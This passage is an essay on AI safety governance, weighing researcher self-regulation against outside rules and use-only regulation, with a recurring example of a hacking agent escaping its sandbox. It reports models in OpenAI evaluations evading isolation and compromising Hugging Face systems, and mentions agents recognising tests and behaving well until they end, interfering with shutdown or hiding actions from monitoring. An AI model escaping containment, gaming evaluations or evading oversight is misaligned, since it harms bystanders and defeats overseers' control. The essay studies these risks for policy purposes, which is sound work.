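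Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, complained that fear of machines taking over the world distracts people from more practical harms. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, replied on Edge, the website for debate among scientists where the essay appeared. He wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which seemed to him infeasible and misdirected. He wanted researchers instead to change the field's goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He compared this with nuclear fusion, where containment is an intrinsic part of the research.

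Russell has made the same point about civil engineers, who have no special name for building bridges that stay up and just call it "building bridges".

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes how bridge designers use safety factors. A designer simulates the bridge on a computer and checks that the force on every steel part stays below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor, such as 3. If a beam would fail at 900 kilonewtons, the force on it must stay below 300 in every simulation. The margin allows for weak steel and for mistakes in the model. Designers cannot work out from theory alone how large the factor should be, so they rely on what the paper calls a "safety culture". An engineer who used a factor of 1.2 to save money would look incompetent to colleagues, whatever those colleagues thought about the rights of the people crossing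 the bridge.

Some AI researchers think their field lacks this culture. *Why They're Worried* (2023) draws on interviews with people who signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. One signatory, Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, points out that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not just build one and let the public try it. Another, the roboticist Alan Winfield, asks people to imagine running a railway on the motto "move fast and break things".

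According to USENIX's *Learning from other fields*, a slide from a computing conference, a quarter of iron truss railway bridges failed in the 1800s, and engineers have since learned to build in redundancy and large safety margins. Licensing laws such as California's also helped. This history is good evidence that a profession can make safety part of its idea of competent work, but weaker evidence that it will do so without disasters or outside pressure.

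Another difficulty with the comparison is that a collapsed bridge no longer works as a bridge, whereas a hacking agent that escapes its sandbox may be working extremely well. In a 2015 essay for Edge, Russell answers that AI researchers have defined success too narrowly. They build machines that are good at pursuing any goal they are given, and treat a bad goal as somebody else's mistake. If a machine whose only goal was to make paper clips turned all available matter into them, Russell would count it as failed AI because its decisions would be "just plain dumb", however well it planned.

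This argument works well for a machine with the wrong goal but less well for misuse, because a stolen hacking agent may do exactly what the thief wants.

### Evidence that something will not happen

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University argues that ordinary AI research and safety research try to prove different kinds of claim. Most AI papers show that a system can do something, and a good average score is reasonable support for that. A safety paper has to show that a system will not do something, even when someone is trying to make it do so.

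Suppose the laboratory claims that its hacking agent never attacks a machine outside an approved list. In testing, one prompt in 1,000 makes the agent break this rule, so it scores 99.9%. On most benchmarks that would be an excellent result. But someone who tried 5,000 different prompts at random would almost certainly find one that worked:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A skilled attacker would probably need far fewer attempts. The laboratory's claim depends on those rare failures, not on the average. An agent might also recognise the test and behave well until it is over, in which case repeating it another 5,000 times would add little.

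Navaie says researchers must look for the absence of dangerous behaviour and, as a separate requirement, report the worst case as well as the average. A team that attacked its model in hundreds of ways and published only the mean result would meet the first requirement but not the second.

He borrows from aviation the principle that evidence should get stronger as the possible harm gets worse. He does not ask AI researchers to meet aviation's limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours, because they have no long accident record to calculate from and nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail. He also accepts that no finite set of tests can prove such a system safe. He wants safety claims to be easy for other people to check and challenge, much as rules for clinical trials make claims about drugs more reliable without covering every patient.

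### A code for safety claims

Navaie's code has eight principles. The last column of the table applies them to the claim about the hacking agent.

| Principle | What researchers must do | For the hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Register plans in advance, and release code, data and models unless there is a documented reason not to | File the test plan before the first run |
| Full reporting | Include failures, null results, funding and conflicts of interest | Report every run in which the agent broke the rule |
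| Claims in proportion to evidence | Match the strength of a claim to measured support | Write "five violations in 5,000 attempts", not "safe" |
| Independent verification | Commission at least one hostile replication of a major safety claim | Ask another team to make the agent attack a forbidden machine |
| Care of research materials | Keep documented, versioned copies | Preserve the exact model tested |
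| Organised scepticism | Have a red team, whose job is to break the system, review the work, and publish its criticism | Print the red team's report beside the paper |
| Accounting for uncertainty | Keep a register of what nobody yet knows, and update it | Record that the agent may have recognised the test |
| Epistemic hygiene | Label speculation, and state what the result does and does not imply | Say that the result may not hold for the next version |

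The full code applies only to claims that someone will use to justify deployment or a governance decision. For early exploratory work, researchers need only label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a simple list of uncertainties.

Publishing everything about a hacking agent would help criminals, so the code includes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. At the first, researchers publish their code, data and tests. At the second, they publish but leave out the dangerous details, such as the model's weights or the prompts that defeat its safeguards. At the third, they share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, who can try to repeat the result or find flaws in it. At the fourth, they announce that the material exists, explain why they are withholding it, and release it once the risk has fallen. Drug companies similarly publish trial protocols and side effects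 but keep the manufacturing method secret.

A laboratory could easily cite danger to hide an embarrassing result. To prevent this, a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer must approve each restriction. Its members write down who might misuse the material, how bad the harm could be, whether a partial release would work, and when they will reconsider. They sign a public log, and anyone can appeal to a new committee. This is a sensible way to handle the conflict between secrecy and checking, but it relies on finding qualified reviewers who have no stake in the decision.

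### How existing papers measure up

Navaie reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, which he coded alone. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in substance. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about red-teaming or robustness, where such testing is the subject. One paper met the standard for transparency and one for complete reporting.

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim (95% confidence interval 0% to 27.8%). He concludes from this that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. But a paper can cite a replication of its main claim only if another team finished it before publication, so the pilot suggests that researchers rarely arrange outside checks in advance. It does not measure how often others test the claims later. A larger study,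 with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

He also scored eight well-known papers against the code, giving each principle 0 for absent, 1 for partial and 2 for met. All four groups of papers averaged zero for full reporting and for structured accounting of uncertainty. He describes independent verification as near zero too, but three of the four groups average 0.75 or 1 in his table. Under his scoring rules, a 1 means strong checking by the researchers themselves but no outside check, so the papers did better than he suggests but still fell short of the standard.

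A second coder scored three of the papers and agreed on 83% of the scores. The overlap is small, but the result suggests that other people could apply the code. Nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow the code contain fewer mistakes or lead to safer systems.

### An audit procedure borrowed from other industries

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems, with auditors who work for the company but did not build the system. They took ideas from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where companies audit their own work before regulators or customers see it.

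The audit has five stages. In scoping, auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could harm. In mapping, they find out who is building it and who else has a stake in it. They then collect documents, including descriptions of the training data and the model, and test the system themselves. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and draw up a plan to reduce the remaining risks. One of their tools is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. Another is the design history file, which comes from the medical device industry and records how the product reached its final form.

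Such an audit could find a fault in the hacking agent's sandbox before the first run. An outside auditor might never be able to do this, because the company would have to reveal an unreleased model. But employees may hesitate to stop a project their managers want, and the procedure gives outsiders no power to overrule those managers.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) argues that accidents can come from mistakes in specifying, building and maintaining a system as well as from flaws in theory. It also argues that when AI systems affect public spaces or sensitive areas of life, a small group of developers and entrepreneurs should not decide alone what counts as safe. An internal audit can check whether a system meets the company's principles, but the people at risk may have had no say in choosing those principles.

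### Douglas on the price of autonomy

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas gives researchers a moral reason to police themselves. She starts from everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent. A reckless person knowingly takes an unreasonable risk with other people's safety, and a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at a phone is still to blame, even if they meant no harm.

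Douglas rejects the view that scientists need only find the truth and can leave the consequences to other people, because a professional role does not usually cancel ordinary duties and knowledge is not so valuable that it outweighs every other good. Scientists could in principle hand this work to someone else. But scientists are often the only people who can see a danger coming, so whoever took on the responsibility would need to follow the research closely and have the power to change or stop it. Most scientists would hate that oversight, so if they want to keep their freedom, they have to consider the foreseeable harms themselves, including the harm that could follow if their results are wrong.

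She holds researchers responsible only for what a reasonable person in their position could foresee. A mathematician whose theorem is used in a weapon 50 years later has probably done nothing wrong. The team with the hacking agent would have a much weaker excuse, since an escape is one of the first things a colleague would ask about.

### Researchers who do not share the field's aims

A rule based on a field's aims gives people who do not share those aims little reason to follow it. An engineer might want the hacking agent only for finding flaws in the company's software, and have no interest in publishing or contributing to science. If other researchers objected that this is not good research, the engineer could agree and carry on.

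One reply is that few people can avoid the field's standards completely. If the company tells customers, investors or a government that the agent is safe, they can reasonably expect evidence. But this gives the company no reason to test an agent it says nothing about. Navaie's code has the same limit, since its duties depend on what a researcher claims.

Another reply is to let institutions apply the rules. He expects few laboratories to take on the cost if their competitors do not, so he wants conferences to require independent checks of important safety claims, and funders to set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets to pay for them. He would also like regulators to write similar requirements into codes and purchasing rules. The rules would still be justified as part of good research, but an engineer who broke them would face a penalty. A company that needs no grants or publications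 would face little pressure to comply unless regulators took part.

Douglas's argument does apply to the engineer, because everyone has a duty not to be reckless, whatever they want from their work. That duty rests on the safety of other people, so the justification is external, although scientists enforce the rule themselves.

### When a good experiment is too dangerous

A duty to produce good evidence does not by itself forbid a dangerous experiment, and may even favour one. The most realistic test of whether the agent would attack strangers is to connect it to the internet and watch. A sandbox protects people, but the agent may behave differently there because the machines look fake, so a researcher who cared only about good evidence might choose the internet.

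The need for careful measurement rules out some dangerous experiments, because an agent with an open connection could cheat. But once the team can record everything and prevent cheating, it no longer has a scientific reason to use a sandbox, even though the experiment may still endanger strangers. Navaie places a moral limit on how researchers get evidence when he writes that they "cannot ethically" test a system to failure if the result could be a catastrophe for civilisation. His eight principles mainly govern the record behind a safety claim, and do not set out which experiments a laboratory may run.

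A broader idea of good research might close the gap. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rigor in AI* that AI researchers usually think of rigour as applying methods correctly, and that it should cover much more, including the assumptions and values behind a project. One of their examples is software that tries to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Better statistics could not fix it, because it relies on the discredited idea that appearance reveals character. They also support judging the quality of research partly by its potential for harm. If other researchers accepted this, they could call the open-network test bad research even if it produced excellent data.

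Harding and Kirk-Giannini also favour a broad view of AI safety. They argue that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever its methods. They reject the idea that the field is just a branch of safety engineering, partly because that definition would exclude philosophical work and proposals to license powerful models.

These broader definitions make considering the danger to strangers part of the researcher's job, but they also make the justification less internal to research. Someone who thinks research is only about knowledge could object that the definition has changed and that concern for outsiders is now being called rigour. Olteanu and colleagues could fairly answer that fields often change their standards, as bridge builders did. But they offer their account as a basis for discussion, without rigid criteria, so two careful researchers could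 follow it and still disagree about whether to run the test.

Douglas would ask whether the knowledge is worth the risk and whether a safer experiment could provide it. For the hacking agent, a more realistic sandbox would probably be enough, in which case connecting the agent to the internet would be reckless. But her argument leaves that judgement to the researchers, who want the result and may underestimate the danger.

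## The view that outsiders must set the rules because they bear the risk

Supporters of outside rules think the people who want a dangerous experiment's result should not decide whether to run it, however conscientious they are. The strangers an escaped agent could hurt have no say in the experiment, gain little from it and usually cannot find out that it is happening.

### People who never agreed to take part

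An accident much like the one in the hacking example has already happened. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

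Hugging Face was in the position of people under the flight path of an experimental aircraft, except that no agency had set limits for the test.

A critic could answer that people do not individually consent to most of the risks they live with. Drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission, and a rule that required the consent of every possible victim would forbid almost all research. The usual reply is that citizens consent collectively, through a government they can vote out. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee takes this position in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It wants a government accountable to Parliament to make the final decisions about which risks society should accept, with advice from researchers and industry.

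On this reading, the argument from consent is about who sets the rules and leaves open how strict they should be. Parliament could, for example, examine the hacking experiment and allow it. The argument is also weaker across borders, since the staff and patients of a hospital in Nairobi have no vote in Britain or the United States.

### A good bet for the laboratory and a bad one for everyone else

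A laboratory that knew the exact danger could still have a reason to go ahead. Take an invented experiment that is worth $10 million to the laboratory and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 billion loss to other people. If the laboratory pays for none of that loss, it comes out $10 million ahead. For everyone together, including the laboratory, the expected result is:

$10 million − (1/1,000 × $50 billion) = −$40 million

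The experiment is therefore worth running for the laboratory but not for society. Economists call the loss an externality because it falls on people outside the decision. This can happen even when the laboratory's staff are neither malicious nor careless.

A risk of 1 in 1,000 is also easy to dismiss, because the experiment will almost certainly end well. But if laboratories ran 100 such experiments in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%:

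1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Competition strengthens the private incentive. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites Uber's 2018 self-driving car crash, in which a pedestrian died. By its account, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that the car would seem overcautious next to competitors' vehicles.

The calculation leaves out benefits to other people, which can be large. If the hacking experiment helped hospitals and banks fix flaws, and those fixes were worth more than $40 million to them, society would gain from it on average. A regulator could make the opposite mistake to the laboratory's and block the experiment, because officials get blamed for accidents but get little credit for discoveries they allow. The externality is a good reason for someone other than the laboratory to weigh the risk, but that person also has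 to count the benefits.

### What liability can and cannot fix

One remedy is to make the laboratory pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the hacking agent has a 1 in 10 chance of escaping and doing $3 million of damage at a hospital, and a better sandbox would cut that chance to 1 in 100. The sandbox costs $100,000 and reduces the expected damage from $300,000 to $30,000. A laboratory that expects to pay for the damage would buy the sandbox, and officials would not need any knowledge of sandboxes.

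This works much less well for the $50 billion loss, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. The table shows the earlier experiment under full liability, again with invented figures.

| What the firm can pay | Expected payment, at a 1 in 1,000 chance | Expected result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0.5 million | $9.5 million gain |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $8 million gain |
| $10 billion | $10 million | Breaks even |
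| $50 billion | $50 million | $40 million loss |

Liability makes the experiment unprofitable on average only for a firm with more than $10 billion to lose. A poorer firm also has too little reason to pay for safeguards. A $5 million safeguard that halved the risk would save other people $25 million on average, but the firm with $2 billion would save only $1 million and would probably not buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A company can create it deliberately by moving a dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets.

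The largest AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion, so the threat of lawsuits might well deter them from this particular gamble. But much of their value depends on investor confidence, which could collapse in the week of the disaster. Some of the losses people fear are also larger than any company could cover.

A government could instead require insurance for the whole loss. A correctly priced policy would cost at least $50 million, and the laboratory would drop the experiment. But it would be hard to find an insurer that could cover $50 billion and tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 one without a record of similar accidents.

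Companies may also avoid liability they could afford. If a thief copied the hacking agent and used it a year later, the victims might never trace it to the laboratory. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that British law gives large developers far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm. In the United States, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), legal protections written for conventional military manufacturers can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk. Legislators could close some of these gaps, but compensation would still come too late for people killed in the accident.

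### What only the laboratory knows

Outsiders could partly protect themselves if they knew what a laboratory was planning. A hospital might disconnect its older machines during a risky test, and a campaign group might ask a court to stop the test. But outsiders usually know only what the laboratory tells them about an unreleased model.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to US Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do or whether companies kept their own safety commitments. The groups asked for mandatory independent audits, standards set by the government instead of the companies, and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating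 AI*, similarly argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view.

Companies sometimes reveal embarrassing events, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, but outsiders cannot tell how many similar events stayed private. A company can also limit what its own reviewers publish. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, said in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some redactions are legitimate, since a full description of a company's defences could help an attacker, but readers of the public version cannot tell which ones are.

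It is often too late for outsiders to learn that a model is dangerous when it is released. The Centre for Future Generations points out that a company may build a dangerous model deliberately, to improve its safety methods, or may discover the danger only after training. It adds that someone could steal the model even if the company never releases it. The centre therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

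### From review boards to resident examiners

Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox made an early proposal for outside control in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, around 2012. They suggested review boards for AI research, like those that review human studies. The boards would look for projects that might lead to artificial general intelligence, a system able to solve problems in almost any field. They could respond with anything from supervision or funding limits to a complete ban, while encouraging safety research.

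The proposal put the decision before the experiment, as the arguments from consent and externality suggest. But it depended on separating general AI from narrow AI. That may have looked feasible when separate programs sorted mail and played chess, but frontier models now do many different tasks, so nearly every project at a frontier laboratory might need review. Limits on grants would also have little effect on a company that funds its own research.

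Recent proposals rely more on the state. *Guardrails for growth*, which the Commons committee published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. One is insufficient controls on training, containment and internal deployment before release, and the committee wants containment to be enforceable. Others include having no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no powers to restrict or halt deployment.

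The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. If the institute judged the hacking agent's sandbox unsafe and the company disagreed, the institute could not order the company to stop. The committee suggests several kinds of law to address such problems, including a duty on developers to prevent harm, and says no single approach would be enough.

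Twelve days after the report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles to a committee of MPs. According to Byrne's transcript, he said that humans should keep control of AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and governments should try to get the most benefit from AI. Burnham said the experts could be embedded in the laboratories. He offered the principles as the start of a conversation, so they do not yet bind anyone.

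*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* develops the idea of embedded experts. It first proposes a common scale of AI hazard levels, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, with required safeguards for each level. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and several defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents.

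Independent examiners would then work inside the companies and check the safeguards. The framework bases this on the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants, and cites the Pentagon's practice of placing inspectors in its contractors' factories while work is under way. An examiner could ask to see the hacking agent's sandbox before the first run, which would address the information problem more directly than a report after an accident. Over the years, though, examiners might come to share the outlook of the company's staff or hope for a job there.

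In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users' access and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown order, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

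After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobedience could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The bill would do much less about research:

- It applies only to companies that offer the technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a firm that never released its model would not be covered.
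- It excludes incidents that occur during red-teaming or other structured testing. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion ends once an agent escapes. The company could answer that the test was still running.
- The emergency power begins only after the Secretary decides that an incident has occurred. A shutdown could limit the harm from an agent that had just escaped, but the people it had already reached would have had no protection from the order.

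Congress has broader proposals too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three from this autumn: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but that requirement alone would not cover experiments on unreleased models.

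### Whether regulators know enough

The strength of the information argument is a problem for its supporters, because if only the laboratory understands its models, a regulator may write bad rules for them.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that officials could enforce a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI. He asks whether the ban would cover a programmer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. He finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require laboratories to evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors, but he asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough.

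The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem in comments on a federal framework proposed by OpenAI. The framework needs several things that do not yet exist, including methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors. The institute expects these to take years to build, so six months looks optimistic for a national hazard scale. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, a deadline that the institute's estimate also puts in doubt.

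Supporters of outside rules can reply that governments already have some expertise. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute draws on three years of testing and research, and observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Its experience shows that a state can employ people who understand frontier models. But the institute wants to help industry develop best practice that could later become formal standards, and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

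Another possibility is a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees US stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that the industry and the administration might soon agree on one, and argued that its success would depend on the details of its design. Such a body could hire from the industry more easily than a ministry. It might also give companies a large part in writing their own rules, which the groups behind the Senate letter want to prevent.

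A better reply is that if nobody can measure loss of control, the laboratory does not know that its agent is safe either, which is a reason for caution about the experiment as well as about regulation. The FAA keeps an unproven aircraft away from cities without first calculating how likely it is to crash. An AI regulator could likewise require a sealed network, complete records and a tested shutdown procedure for the hacking agent without predicting what the agent would do.

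This answers the objection for simple precautions. It helps much less with a licence, because someone has to set the threshold for refusing one. A regulator with poor measurements could stop harmless work or, perhaps worse, approve dangerous work and make people feel safer.

### Whether research would move abroad

A country with strict rules might lose the research and keep much of the danger. Suppose the invented experiment takes place in a country that would bear half of any loss. The country's expected loss is $25 million and its laboratory gains $10 million, so allowing the experiment leaves the country $15 million worse off on average. If a rule stops the experiment, the country avoids that cost. But if the laboratory moves the experiment abroad, the country loses the $10 million gain and still faces the $25 million expected loss.

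On these numbers, the rule helps the country only if the chance of relocation is below 60%:

$15 million ÷ $25 million = 0.6

The limit would be lower if the new host had weaker safeguards, and higher if moving forced the laboratory to scale back the experiment.

Politicians often combine this worry with a broader fear that regulation will slow growth. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker said that the United States feared falling behind China, while Britain feared impeding growth and pointed to damage from regulation in Europe. The speaker countered that regulation was "not antithetical to growth" and asked whether ministers would consider regulating AI's development as well as its use. Rep. Lieu's office quotes a supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act who expects developers with reliable controls to win customers that their competitors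 cannot. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly says that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it.

These replies deal with growth better than with relocation. A company could move a dangerous experiment abroad and still sell its well-controlled products at home. To discourage this, a government could make access to its market depend on how a company conducts research everywhere, although inspectors would have trouble checking a laboratory in another country. Moving would also cost a frontier laboratory more than it would cost a small software firm, because the laboratory needs enormous data centres and staff who are hard to find.

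If countries agreed on rules, AI developers would have fewer places to move to avoid them. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, which it hopes Britain can help bring about during its G20 presidency in 2027. Britain could not achieve much alone because, as the committee notes, companies based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models.

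## The view that research should stay free and only uses be regulated

A person can accept that AI might hurt strangers and still think rules on research are a mistake. On this view, governments should regulate the hiring program, the medical device or the weapon, and leave alone the research behind them. Powerful supporters of this position have included Vice President JD Vance, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI's development would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", as the R Street Institute records. The same administration, however, later used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

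### Regulating jets in 1925

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gave the best-known version of this argument while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In an October 2023 interview with the Financial Times, reproduced by Today in the Markets, he said that regulating leading AI models would be like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before they were invented. That June he had made a similar comparison with turbojets in 1930, according to Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023). He thought the debate about AI wiping out humanity was premature until there was a design that could learn as well as a cat. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* quotes him as calling the regulation of research and development "incredibly counterproductive" and accusing its supporters of seeking regulatory capture, in which large firms shape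 the rules to keep out smaller ones.

LeCun is right about detailed rules. The first jet airliner, the Comet, entered service in 1952, and in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air because metal fatigue had weakened their pressurised cabins. Nobody in 1925 could have written a useful test for this kind of failure, and a committee that tried might have written a rule about propellers that no jet could have met.

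But the United States began regulating aviation in 1926, only a year after LeCun's date. The Air Commerce Act had the government license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, none of which required knowledge of jets. An AI law could similarly make laboratories register, keep records and report accidents long before anyone knew enough to set a numerical limit on risk.

The comparison also depends on which AI systems a rule covers. LeCun was talking about human-level AI, which he still doubts large language models will reach. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models, a different approach, according to Brown University (2026). But existing models got into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's tests, even if they were far below human level.

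Existing technologies can be hard to forecast too. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that forecasters predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off or shrink, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. An AI rule based on this year's models could be out of date by the time it takes effect.

A related argument is that regulators need research to know what to regulate. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, gives the example of car safety. Insurers and governments collect accident reports, engineers design crash tests around them, and regulators use the results to update safety standards. He wants an international body, modelled roughly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to study AI's risks similarly. The hacking experiment is research of this kind. If a licensing office blocked it, officials would know less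 about what hackers could soon do.

The history of cars also shows that waiting can do harm. Frazier writes that for decades people discovered the dangers of cars mainly through bad luck, and that ideally the research would have come no later than the Model T. His argument supports more research on risk, and perhaps faster approval for that research, better than it supports having no rules.

### Polanyi's republic of science

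Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that no central authority could steer science well. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) imagines a group doing a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each person takes a share of the pieces and works alone, they get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. If they all work in sight of one another, each can respond whenever someone else places a piece. A manager who told everyone where to look would limit the group to the ability of one person. He argues that scientists coordinate in the same way as the group working in sight of one another, by reading each other's published results and choosing their own next problems.

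Polanyi adds that nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. He concludes that "you can kill or mutilate" the advance of science but "you cannot shape it".

This is a good argument against a ministry that chooses which AI ideas researchers may pursue. It is much weaker against a rule about sandboxes, which leaves the choice of problem to the researcher. Polanyi was answering people who wanted to direct science towards public welfare, and he explicitly set aside the work of industrial and government laboratories. His system also relies on open publication, and when a company keeps its methods secret, other researchers can't build on them.

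The story about relativity supports caution as well as freedom, since the use that the two men failed to foresee was a bomb. Polanyi also wanted scientists to remain under some authority, with scientific opinion controlling appointments, journals and grants, and keeping out cranks. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes his warnings seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate. A moderate version might bar outsiders from choosing research questions but still let them protect bystanders from the methods researchers use.

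### The 2018 exchange

In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (Communications of the ACM, 2018), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed regulating AI applications in areas such as transport, medicine and politics, but not AI research. He thought this would do less harm to innovation and be more practical, because research goes on all over the world and nobody can define AI precisely enough to say which research a law should cover. Another essay in the journal that year agreed with him about research but disagreed about nearly everything that comes after it.

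Etzioni had five guidelines for applications:

- Nobody should turn AI into a weapon.
- The laws that apply to an AI system's human operator should apply to what the system does.
- An AI system should disclose that it is not human.
- It should not keep or reveal confidential information without permission from the source.
- It should not increase existing bias.

Existing agencies would enforce them, so the people who already regulate cars would handle driverless cars.

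In their reply, *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer favoured "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new things without asking first and the law responds to harm afterwards. Their main worry was the unseen victims of regulation. Newspapers can name the people killed by a bad drug that a regulator approved, but not those who died waiting for a good one. By their account, the US drug regulator's delay over misoprostol, a treatment for stomach ulcers, led to up to 15,000 deaths. They also cited a model in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars caused 15,500 extra deaths and a 25% delay caused 112,400.

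Those figures assume that driverless cars would prevent most crashes. They also describe delays to products, so they count more against Etzioni's position than against rules on research. For example, spending a week checking the hacking agent's sandbox would not delay a finished medicine.

Economists have reason to worry about rules on research in particular. Brookings' *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* notes that companies usually have too little incentive to innovate, and that overly strong regulation makes this worse and reduces experimentation. Suppose an experiment costs a laboratory $5 million, earns it $6 million and gives other people $20 million in benefits. A rule that added $2 million in costs would make the experiment unprofitable, and if the laboratory cancelled it, society would lose a net benefit of $21 million. In other cases, a laboratory gains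 from an experiment that is too dangerous for everyone else, and a regulator would often struggle to tell the two kinds of experiment apart in advance.

Neither essay defended complete freedom. O'Sullivan and Thierer allowed that "killer robots" or threats to human existence might need more serious control. Etzioni's ban on weapons covered cyberweapons, and it applied to creating killing machines as well as using them. A program that breaks into computers by itself looks a lot like a cyberweapon, even if its makers built it to help defenders, so the hacking agent might fall under Etzioni's first guideline while it was still a research project.

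### Where harm happens

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a fuller account of why regulators should concentrate on use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products, and from the slow process by which people and organisations come to rely on those products. They argue that the benefits and risks both arise mainly from deployment.

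One of their examples is a program that the health software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. A trial in working hospitals could expose this fault, which a rule about laboratory conduct might well have left undetected.

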